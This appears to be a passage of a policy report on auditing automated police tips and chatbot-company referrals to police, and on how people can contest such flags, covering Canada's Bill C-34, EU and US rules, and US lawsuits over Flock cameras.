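A notice to the defense helps only people whom prosecutors charge. In the invented notice to Anna Hale's lawyer, officers stopped 2,000 cars after travel-pattern flags and found contraband in 160. Most of the other 1,840 drivers would have received a warning and driven on, so no judge would have heard about the flags on their cars. An audit can examine all 2,000 stops together, along with the flags nobody acted on.

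Audits can also find errors that would never come up at a trial. In 2016 the California State Auditor reviewed CalGang, a database that police across the state used to record suspected gang members. The auditor found 42 people who were supposedly less than a year old when police entered them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members". No defense lawyer would have come across these entries, because infants are not charged with crimes. The next year, California put its justice department in charge of the database and required regular audits. Officers entered the CalGang records by hand, but a list compiled by software can also go unchecked.

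### How an audit would work

An audit of automated tips would have four parts:

1. A log that connects each flag to the person who received it, what police did and what they found.
2. A random sample of cases that the software did not flag, to estimate what it misses.
3. A calculation of precision for different groups of people.
4. A comparison of officers' stated reasons with the log.

The log matters most because the other checks depend on it. With invented times, it might contain these entries for Hale and for a driver who had no drugs:

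| Entry | Recorded by | Hale | Another driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software | 1:05 p.m., unusual route | 9:20 a.m., unusual route |
| Tip | Messaging system | 1:40 p.m., text to a deputy | 9:45 a.m., text to a deputy |
| Action | Officer and dispatch system | 2:25 p.m., stop and consent search | 10:10 a.m., stop and consent search |
| Outcome | Officer | Two kilograms of cocaine | Nothing found, warning for speeding |

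Nobody should be able to change these entries later. The agency can ensure this by storing with each entry a hash of the entry before it. If an analyst alters the 1:40 text, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. The agency could recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change, so it should send the latest hash every day to an outside body, such as an inspector general.

A hash can't stop an officer from typing something false, or an analyst from sending the tip through a private group chat. But the software can also record who looked at each flag. If an analyst opened the flag on a car and a deputy stopped that car an hour later, but the log contains no tip, an auditor has good reason to question them both.

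The log would be a sensitive list of people whom software had wrongly flagged as suspects. Auditors can work with codes instead of names and plate numbers, and the law should forbid detectives from searching the log for suspects.

### Estimating what the software misses

Suppose a chatbot company's classifier scores conversations from 0 to 100 and flags those above 80. In one month it flags 5,000 conversations, and reviewers judge 300 of them to be serious. Another 50,000 score between 60 and 80. An auditor reads a random 1,000 of these and finds four that are just as serious. This suggests about 200 in the whole group, so the classifier is catching 60 percent of the serious conversations at best. Because the sample is small, the true number in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 510.

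The remaining 99 million conversations score below 60. If the auditor reads 3,000 of them and finds no serious ones, there could still be about 99,000, because finding no cases in a sample of *n* rules out only rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Concentrating on conversations just below the threshold therefore makes sense, and it also limits the intrusion on people nobody suspects.

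Auditors can estimate how many smugglers travel-pattern software misses by checking whether it had flagged cars in which officers found drugs without any tip, since auditors cannot search cars at random. If the software had flagged only 30 of 200 such cars, it probably misses most smugglers. The estimate would be rough, because drivers caught this way may differ from smugglers whom police never stop.

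### Comparing groups and checking reasons

Suppose that half of the 2,000 drivers in Hale's notice were Hispanic, and that officers found contraband in 50 of their cars and 110 of the other drivers' cars. The flags would have a precision of 5 percent for Hispanic drivers and 11 percent for the other drivers. One explanation is that the software flags Hispanic drivers on weaker grounds.

The gap would not prove this, because it could arise even if the software used the same threshold for everyone. The software might flag every car with at least a 4 percent chance of carrying drugs. If most of the flagged Hispanic drivers were barely above 4 percent and some of the others were far above it, the averages would differ. An auditor should therefore compare drivers with similar scores. Knowing how many drivers of each group passed the cameras would also help, since a group may be flagged more often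 because the agency put more cameras where that group lives.

An auditor would check officers' stated reasons for stops by matching tips to stop reports by plate number and time. The deputy who stopped Hale at 2:25 had received a tip by text at 1:40, but his report mentions only a lane change. One such report may be an oversight, and a defense lawyer with one client could not show a pattern. If deputies stop one in 400 passing cars but four in five of the cars named in tips, and their reports never mention tips, the department has a policy of hiding the tips.

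After a mother complained that Los Angeles officers had wrongly labeled her son a gang member, the police department made a similar comparison of officers' interview cards with body-camera video and found false entries. In July 2020 California's attorney general barred police across the state from using the department's CalGang records.

### What companies publish about referrals

Companies that refer chatbot users to the police publish very little of what an auditor would need. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company gave no breakdown of the figure.

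The count of referrals is a welcome start, but it doesn't show how selective the reviewers were. They might have read 300 conversations and referred most of the users, or read 100,000 and referred almost none. OpenAI also did not state how many referrals led to a visit, an arrest or no action. It may not know, because police have no general duty to tell a company what they found. But 200 cases are few enough for somebody to follow up on each one.

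The public knows more about some of Anthropic's referrals, but mainly because journalists obtained police records. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* describes a wider study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, *AI Accomplices?*, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published on November 23, 2026. The study examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta disclose about how they handle violent content. This focus is sensible because users have only such public statements to go on when deciding what to tell a chatbot. But published policies cannot show how reviewers behave, and the study does not cover OpenAI, the company at the center of the Tumbler Ridge case.

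A regulator with the power to demand answers can learn more. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned several companies that offer AI companions. Two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Neither Nomi nor another company, Chai, stated that it reported child sexual abuse material to the authorities or to NCMEC. If these companies published only a count of their reports, a reader could mistake a low number for a sign of safe services.

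### Canada's proposed safety plans

In February 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy called on Canada to make chatbot companies disclose their thresholds for contacting police, which it described as "entirely internal and opaque". The government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, as Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) records. Under clause 58, in the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot company would have to file a digital safety plan with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would include:

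- the "criteria and processes, if any" by which the company decides whether to notify police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone
- the number of notifications
- the name of each police agency that the company notified
- the circumstances of each notification.

The words "if any" mean that the bill does not require a company to refer anyone. The company would have to describe its threshold, but could set it wherever it liked or have none.

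The company must also publish the plan, but the public version must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about notifications that could prejudice a criminal investigation. It may also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information. A company might argue that its criteria are confidential. The public would then learn how many users it had reported but not why, although the Commission would still see the full plan.

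The bill would give approved research organizations access to inventories of the data behind the plans, but those inventories exclude users' conversations with the chatbot, so researchers could not use them to judge whether a referral was justified. Clause 58 also does not require companies to report what police found, or how many flagged users their reviewers decided not to refer. Parliament could still require companies to report both, which would provide the best evidence of whether a threshold was too high or too low.

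The bill is before the House of Commons heritage committee. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), one day of public testimony remained on December 5, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the debate has concerned the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate, with much less attention to the referral clause.

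Even if the bill passes quickly, the reports may be slow to arrive. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes Conservative MP Jacob Mantle, who said that the government estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. The advocacy group OpenMedia has asked for a more independent regulator and for safety plans that also protect users' rights (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). For referrals, that could mean requiring a company to report how it avoids sending police to harmless people as well as how it catches dangerous ones.

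### The Justice Centre's objection

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, wants Parliament to reject the bill. In a paper for the group, Hannaford (2026) argues that it would lead companies to monitor everyone's conversations. Clause 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service. A company would have to scan every message to find all of these. Hannaford expects people to avoid sensitive subjects as a result, even if they are only researching terrorism or crime.

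Hannaford also fears that police will receive private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. Canada's Supreme Court held in *R. v. Spencer* (2014) that police needed legal authority to get a subscriber's identity from an internet provider, even if the provider was willing to hand it over. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* adds that the duty to disclose their criteria will probably encourage companies to report more users.

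The objection about scanning is correct, but it applies to clause 51, not to the safety plans. Clause 51 requires the chatbot to point the user toward help, which software could do without keeping a record. It does not send anyone's messages to the police. The major companies already scan conversations and refer some users, so removing the reporting clause would hide the practice again without ending it.

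The worry that the act encourages referrals is harder to dismiss. A company that breaks the act risks a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The act does not penalize a company for making few referrals, but an executive worried about the penalty may not want to file a plan that reports none. Requiring companies to report mistaken referrals too would give them a reason to avoid making mistaken referrals as well as too few.

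A duty to report every threat would create much stronger pressure to report. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* argues that it would flood police with ambiguous fragments of conversation. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, police knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. Bill C-34 requires disclosure but not referrals, which seems right for now because nobody yet has the figures to set a sensible legal threshold.

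### Europe's rules for police software

European law regulates the software more directly. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the passenger-data case mentioned earlier, the Court of Justice set strict conditions for the screening system.

Officials must set the criteria for a suspicious pattern in advance and review them regularly. The criteria must take account of facts that point toward innocence as well as guilt. Staff must examine each match individually under clear rules, and police must give the result of that review priority over the computer's result. The screening unit must document its work so that others can check whether it was lawful.

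The Court also barred self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that it might be impossible to explain why such a system had flagged a particular passenger, which would make it hard for the passenger to challenge the result. The ruling is less clear about a model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged, because it does not rewrite its own criteria but can be just as hard to explain.

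The 2016 directive behind the system requires records of who consulted or received the data and for what purpose. It also requires annual counts of the passengers the software flagged. Without those counts, no one could have calculated how often the matches were wrong.

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that helps a human use objective, verifiable facts to assess someone's involvement in a crime.

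Hale's flag would be a borderline case. EU law defines profiling to include automated analysis of a person's movements, which is what the travel-pattern software did. But according to the act's preamble, the ban does not cover tools that customs authorities use to predict where drugs are, for example "on the basis of known trafficking routes". An agency could argue that its software looks for cocaine, not criminals. That distinction works for a tool that recommends inspecting a certain ferry, but is much weaker for one that picks out a particular woman's car after studying a month of her journeys.

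Other police software that profiles people or assesses their risk of offending generally counts as high-risk. Developers must build in automatic logging. Police must keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the system. Those people must know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily. Police must also register these systems, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

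These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027. The six-month minimum for keeping logs also looks too short, because criminal cases often take longer. The Arizona driver who learned after his conviction that the DEA had requested his stop would have found no logs left to examine. The list of high-risk police uses covers systems used by police or on their behalf, so it would mostly not cover a chatbot company that scans conversations for its own reasons.

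### The federal rules in the United States

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. It presumes that several law enforcement uses are high-impact, such as risk assessments of individuals. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the requirements for such systems, which are to test them before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations.

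The phrase "principal basis" could exclude the flags that most need an audit. In Hale's case, the agency could say that the stop was based on a lane change and the search on her consent, and that the software only suggested whom to follow. An agency that conceals a tip could then also argue that the rules do not apply to it. The better reading is that the flag was the principal basis for the analyst's decision to send a deputy after her, and the budget office could add a sentence to confirm this.

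The memorandum does not bind county deputies or private companies, and it exempts national security systems.

| | Bill C-34, clause 58 | EU passenger-data rules | EU AI Act, high-risk duties | US memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Chatbot companies | Passenger-data units | Developers and police | Federal agencies |
| Human review of each flag | Not required | Required | Oversight required | Oversight required |
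| Records | Criteria and referrals | Who received data, and why | Automatic system logs | Tests and impact assessments |
| Must record what police found | No | No | No | No |
| Status | In committee | In force | Due December 2027 | In force |

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to link a flag to what police eventually found, which is the most important part of the audit described above. Germany's air passenger figures show that a government can do this, since they cover cases from the software's match to an officer's action.

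### Whether anyone reads the logs

In October 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union objected that audit logs protect nobody if no one reads them. Evidence from California and Kansas supports this. California has required agencies with license plate readers to plan for periodic audits since 2016, but in 2020 the State Auditor examined four agencies and found that they had failed to audit how their officers used the systems. In 2023 Flock's camera system recorded, but did not stop, 228 searches by Lee Nygaard, the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, who looked up his ex-girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times. He entered reasons such as a missing child.

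Outside reviews of logs have still led to changes in practice. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that an audit had found that Flock was giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois license plate data, in breach of state law. Flock then paused its federal pilot programs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million Flock searches and found that some agencies had used the network in connection with protests. Both examples suggest that the person reviewing the logs should not work for the police department. A state auditor who checks a few hundred random entries each month would probably deter more misuse than a police supervisor who has access to every entry but no time to review them.

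Officers can also make a log less useful by entering vague reasons for their searches. The Oklahoma deputy who looked up Melisa Kyle's car typed "traffic violation" and "investigation". A drop-down menu would just make vague reasons quicker to enter. Requiring a case number is better because an auditor can look up the case, although officers sometimes need to search before a case exists. Vague entries are still useful evidence. If one deputy writes "investigation" for 90 percent of his searches and his colleagues do so for 10 percent, a supervisor can see which deputy to question.

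### Whether human review works

Most of these rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, and people are often bad at this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies make faulty software look safe and let officials shift blame onto whoever approved its output.

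People are more likely to miss rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A reviewer who reads a thousand harmless conversations for every dangerous one has a harder task, because the targets are even rarer. Reviewers who fear blame may instead approve every flag to be safe.

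An agency can measure both problems. Airports project false images of weapons onto X-ray screens to test whether the staff notice. A chatbot company could slip invented threats and violent short stories into its reviewers' queue, and count how often they refer the threats and discard the stories. The share of flags that reviewers reject also helps show whether they are checking. German staff rejected 59 percent of air passenger matches in 2025, so they were not approving everything. If reviewers reject almost nothing, either the software is excellent or they have stopped checking, and the company would be able to tell which from their results on the planted cases.

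### Small departments and unwilling vendors

Nearly half of American local police departments have fewer than ten full-time officers, and few of them could run an audit. A state office could do it instead, auditing a few departments each year. The agency or company that sends a tip already holds most of the log, so the officer would only have to add what happened. Since 2022, California has required even its smallest departments to record the reason for and result of every stop, along with the driver's perceived race. The state office could combine such records with the tips.

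Vendors may refuse to cooperate with an audit, usually because they consider their software a trade secret. But an auditor can calculate precision without the code, using only the list of people the software flagged and what police found. Checking for misses does require the vendor's scores for unflagged cases. A police department can require these scores in its contract and buy from another company if the vendor refuses. It has no such leverage over a chatbot company that volunteers a tip, so a law like Bill C-34 is more useful there. Police can still log every referral they receive, whether or not the company publishes anything.

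An audit can help end a program even when the records are poor. The Los Angeles Police Department's LASER program used a points system and data analysis to identify "chronic offenders" for extra police attention. In March 2019 the department's inspector general reported that officers had applied the criteria inconsistently and that nearly half of the people on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The data were too unreliable to establish whether the program reduced crime. The chief shut the program down the following month, though activists had also campaigned against it for years.

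## Challenging a flag when no charge follows

In September 2025 a police officer pulled over Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from northern Virginia, as she drove from New Orleans toward Florida. He said she had spent too long in the left lane, then asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans. After she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum, he relaxed, said he was with the FBI and told her that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He had doubted her story because his software had no sightings of her car in New Orleans. He let her sit in his car and look at the software, which showed a map of the country with circles where cameras had photographed her plate.

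Knowles told this story to the American Civil Liberties Union, where Stanley (2026) published it in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*. The account rests on her memory alone, and it is unclear which agency's software the officer was using. Stanley expects that most drivers in Knowles's position will not get such a demonstration.

Once the officer told Knowles what he doubted, she resolved it with a pamphlet. If he had not told her, she would have driven away thinking that the stop was about the left lane. She had no criminal case, so no prosecutor owed her any disclosure and no judge would have asked why the officer chose her car. She could have complained about the lane violation, but not about a gap in the camera data that she knew nothing about.

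### Four parts of contestability

To contest a flag, a person needs:

1. notice that the flag exists
2. access to the reasons for it
3. a decision-maker who can correct the record
4. a remedy for the harm it caused.

Knowles got notice and some of the reasons because one officer was unusually open. She cannot tell whether he cleared the flag. If he didn't, the next officer to scan her plate may see the same map and stop her again.

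Since 2017, California police have had to send an adult a letter explaining why they plan to enter him in a shared gang database before they do so, unless the letter would compromise an active investigation. He can dispute the entry with the police department and, if that fails, ask a court to order his removal. No state appears to give drivers the same rights over a travel-pattern flag.

### Suing the police

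A federal statute, 42 U.S.C. 1983, lets people sue state and local officers who violate their constitutional rights. Officers can claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier court decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

That defense failed in September 2026 for two officers in Alexandria, Louisiana, who had stopped Mario Rosales for supposedly not signaling a turn. They frisked him, questioned him about drugs and held him and his girlfriend for 21 minutes. Dashcam video showed his turn signal blinking, according to Reason's *The 5th Circuit rejects qualified immunity for cops who searched a driver* (2026). The Fifth Circuit held that the law clearly forbids officers to stop someone without reasonable suspicion and then invent a violation. The ruling allowed the suit to continue but did not decide who wins.

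Rosales and Alek Schott each had video of the supposed violation, and Schott won $76 from a Texas county. Under *Whren*, a driver who actually forgot to signal usually has no claim over the stop itself.

Federal officers are even harder to sue, because section 1983 generally does not cover them. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper sue a Border Patrol agent personally over an alleged Fourth Amendment violation. Knowles would probably have to sue the United States itself if the officer who stopped her did work for the FBI, under a statute that covers some wrongs, such as false arrest.

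People who only suspect that software has flagged them have even less chance in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was about to. A driver would have the same problem, since she would need proof of the flag to bring the lawsuit that might uncover it.

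Being on a police list may not be enough either. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville, Kentucky, sent about 800 merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man whose shoplifting charge was soon dismissed. The Supreme Court held that the damage to his reputation did not by itself violate his right to due process.

### The package theft in Colorado

On September 22, 2025, somebody stole a $25 package from a porch in Bow Mar, Colorado. According to the complaint described in Torpey's *Colorado Woman Sues Flock After Cameras Used in False Package-Theft Accusation* (2026), Flock's cameras had recorded Chrisanna Elser's truck entering the town at 11:52 a.m. and leaving at 12:09 p.m. Five days later, Sergeant Jamie Milliman, whose department polices Bow Mar under contract, came to her home with a criminal summons. ABC News' *Woman sues Flock, officer after cameras used in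 alleged mistaken theft charge* (2026) reports that he told her he had video of her taking the package but refused to show it, and that he would not look at the data from her truck and phone.

Elser gathered evidence for her defense before any court hearing. She had been at a tailor's, more than a quarter of a mile from the porch, and her truck's cameras showed that it had not stopped at the porch. The complaint says that she and her husband contacted officials a dozen times in nine days without persuading anyone to look at the evidence. On October 11 she sent it to the police chief, Bret Cottrell. He voided the summons four days later and called her work "nicely done btw".

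The department later reprimanded Milliman for his unprofessional demeanor. Arguably the bigger problem was that he had treated a truck's presence in town as proof that its owner was a thief. Elser knew of the accusation and eventually found someone who could withdraw it, but she had to prove her innocence without seeing the main evidence against her. Someone without video of their journeys from their own car might have had to wait for trial.

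On October 5, 2026, Elser sued Flock, Milliman, Cottrell and both towns in federal court. She argues that the company acted jointly with the police in searching her movements without a warrant. She also accuses it of negligence for letting officers search without a warrant, a case number or a supervisor's approval. Flock replied that its system had correctly located her truck and that interpreting the result was the department's job. Two days after the filing, no judge had ruled on the constitutional claims or on her request to represent other Colorado drivers (Luckey, 2026, *Flock Safety Sued After Police Track Colorado Woman and Wrongly Accuse Her*), and no ruling appears to have followed.

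Flock's reply is good here because Elser agrees that the plate readings were accurate. It would be weaker if a camera had misread the plate. In February 2026, such a misreading led police in Sherwood, Arkansas, to hold a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back seat, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The reply would be weakest for a travel-pattern flag, where the vendor's software interprets the readings.

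Lindsay Isaacs, whom Florida police had jailed over a fatal crash, sued in June 2026 and has asked for a jury trial. Her complaint also focuses on the investigators. WFTV's *Woman cleared of charges in deadly I-4 crash demands jury trial* (2026) reports that she accuses two Highway Patrol sergeants of skipping proper investigative steps and testifying to damage on her car.

### Asking for the records

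The website HaveIBeenFlocked.com publishes Flock search logs released under public-records laws. Tyler Murkerson, a Georgia man, learned from it that police had searched for his car. He had earlier told his wife that deputies were following him, and she suggested he was imagining it. *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (Torpey, 2026) describes his suit, filed in October against Flock, Coweta County, its sheriff and several others. The suit alleges that deputies searched for his Toyota five times in 197 days while he was suing the sheriff over an arrest. No court has yet tested the allegations.

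Murkerson learned of the searches from the logs, but the reasons officers had typed for the two disclosed so far were "info" and "37". Flock has announced that it will require case codes by the end of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Flock faces lawsuit after deputies allegedly used its cameras to retaliate* (2026). That should help people in his position find out which investigation, if any, prompted a search.

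Drivers can also ask for the images. In December 2025 William Freeman asked police in Boulder, Colorado, for all Flock pictures of his vehicle. They refused, saying that department policy and their contract with Flock allowed searches only for criminal investigations. On November 18, 2026 Judge Michael Kotlarczyk declined to dismiss Freeman's lawsuit. He reasoned that a government body "may not, by contract, evade its statutory obligations" (Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, *Judge*, 2026). He did not decide whether the camera network violates the state constitution.

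The ruling is valuable because a department could otherwise sign away its duties under the records law. It may come too late for the pictures Freeman asked for, since Flock deletes images after 30 days. Those pictures would not have revealed a flag anyway, because his request, reprinted in Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), was for raw images and "not analytics or investigative records".

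Another driver, Ferranti, is convinced that software prompted a stop by Seward County deputies. Ferranti obtained a record of plate readings, but it does not show why anyone was interested in them. Reason's *Was it a coincidental traffic stop or AI powered surveillance* (2026) reports that Joshua Windham, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, saw the record and said it could equally mean that an officer had looked up the car or that the car had appeared on a wanted list.

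### Appealing to the company

Google also closed the account of the San Francisco father it had reported over medical photos of his toddler, according to The New York Times. He lost his email, his family pictures and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number. He appealed and explained that the photos were for a doctor, but Google refused to restore the account.

Police searched the father's Google data under a warrant and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator then had trouble telling him so because his email address and phone number no longer worked. He appealed again and sent Google the police report, but the account stayed closed.

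A company may reasonably have stricter rules than the criminal law, and a decision not to charge someone doesn't prove that he followed them. But the police had investigated the same suspicion that led Google to close the father's account, and they knew more than Google's reviewers did. Neither the police nor Google could correct the other's record. A lawsuit would also have been difficult, because federal law protects companies from most claims over their reports of abuse material.

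EU law now gives users somewhat more protection. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users reasons for suspending an account, and larger online platforms must also offer an appeal that is not fully automated. But a private storage service or chatbot may not count as an online platform, because it does not mainly spread users' material to the public. The act also does not expressly require a company that reverses a ban to withdraw its report to the police.

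### Access through a regulator in Europe

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive gives people the right to ask police what data they hold about them, to have errors corrected, and to have unlawfully held data deleted. A driver can ask without knowing that a flag exists. Police may limit their answer to protect an investigation, public security or other people's rights.

If police refuse to show a flagged person her file, she can ask a data protection regulator to check it. This is called indirect access because the regulator sees the data on her behalf, and she may not see it herself. The regulator may tell her only that it has made the necessary checks.

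In 2016 the Belgian authorities refused a man the security clearance he needed to help dismantle installations at an event in Brussels, because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. He later asked the police data regulator for access to his data, and it eventually told him only that it had carried out the checks. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled (C-333/22) that people must be able to challenge such an answer in court, and that the court must be able to examine the reasons behind it.

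Indirect access lets a regulator review a flag and make a decision without alerting the suspect, but the regulator can check only what the file contains. Knowles could not have sent the regulator her museum pamphlet, because she would not have known that anyone doubted she had been in New Orleans.

| Route | Notice | Reasons | Power to correct | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit against police | Needed before suing | Through questioning under oath, if the suit survives | A court, within limits | Money, sometimes an order |
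| Suit against a vendor | Needed before suing | The same | Largely untested | Largely untested |
| Company appeal | Of the ban, not always of the referral | Often brief | The company, for its own account | Account restored |
| Public-records request | Sometimes | Rarely | None | Copies of records |
| EU access rights | On request, with exceptions | Partial | Police, regulator or court | Correction, deletion or compensation |

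### The case against notice

Telling people they have been flagged can do serious harm. A man planning a shooting might act sooner if a chatbot company told him it had called the police. Someone who abuses a child might destroy the evidence or threaten the child into silence. Letters would also frighten many people whom nobody was investigating, because the CyberTipline alone receives millions of reports a year and most would lead to no police contact.

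American banks must report certain suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, and 31 U.S.C. 5318(g) bars them, and officials who know of a report, from telling the customer. Banks and other financial firms file more than four million such reports a year. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, police followed up on a median of about 4 percent. This suggests that most reported customers never hear from the police, although the group wants lighter reporting duties and so had a reason to publicize a low figure.

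Secrecy makes sense at the start of a money-laundering inquiry, because a customer can empty an account in minutes. But the ban on telling customers about a report has no general end date. A customer whose bank closes her account after a mistaken report may never learn why, and so may never be able to correct the report.

No comparable federal ban covers a chatbot company's report of a threat. Extending the bank rule to AI-generated tips would be a mistake, at least once police have acted. A driver whose car police have searched already knows they suspected her of something, so a letter about the tip months later would seldom ruin an investigation. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported learned of the flag through her arrest, but someone whom police visit and then leave alone may never learn where the tip came from.

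### Notice after a delay

Wiretap law is a better model. Under 18 U.S.C. 2518(8)(d), a judge must ensure that the people named in a wiretap order are notified within 90 days after the wiretap ends, whether or not prosecutors charge them. The judge can postpone the notice for good cause. German law also requires notice of many covert measures once notifying people would no longer endanger the investigation, and police generally need a court's approval to delay it beyond twelve months.

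American courts authorize only a few thousand wiretaps a year, so a notice rule for automated tips would need a narrower trigger than the flag itself. It could apply when a flag leads to a stop, a search or a visit to someone's home. In the invented example of 2,000 stops a year, the agency would have to send at most 1,840 letters, about 35 a week, to people whose cars contained no contraband. Each letter would name the agency, summarize the reason for the flag and explain how to dispute it. People whose flags led to no action could have a right to ask about them, as in Europe.

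A judge could postpone a letter that might endanger a victim or an investigation. An abusive husband could learn of his wife's trip from a letter sent to him as the car's registered owner, so the agency should write to the driver whom the officer identified and let her choose another address.

The history of the no-fly list suggests that agencies can tell people whether they have been flagged and still run a flagging system. For years the US government would not confirm whether it had barred someone from flying. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled in *Latif v. Holder* that the government's complaint procedure was unconstitutional. The government still keeps the list, but after the ruling it began telling Americans who had been refused boarding, and who complained, whether they were on it, sometimes with a summary of the reasons.

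### Making officers state their reasons

Since January 2024, California officers have had to state the reason for a traffic or pedestrian stop before asking about a crime or traffic violation. They may withhold the reason if they reasonably believe doing so is necessary to protect life or property from an imminent threat. They must also record the reason in any citation or police report that results from the stop.

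The law should discourage stops for which an officer has no reason ready, but an officer can satisfy it with a pretext. The officer who stopped Knowles began by citing the left lane as the reason. Anna Hale's deputy could truthfully have told her that she had changed lanes without signaling, without revealing anything about the cameras.

Legislators could close this gap by requiring officers to record whether another agency or an automated system had directed them to the person. The officer would not have to disclose this at the roadside, where it might alert the rest of a smuggling ring, but the record would trigger the delayed letter. An officer could still lie on the form, but if the agency that sent the tip keeps the kind of log described in the previous section, an auditor could check the form against it.
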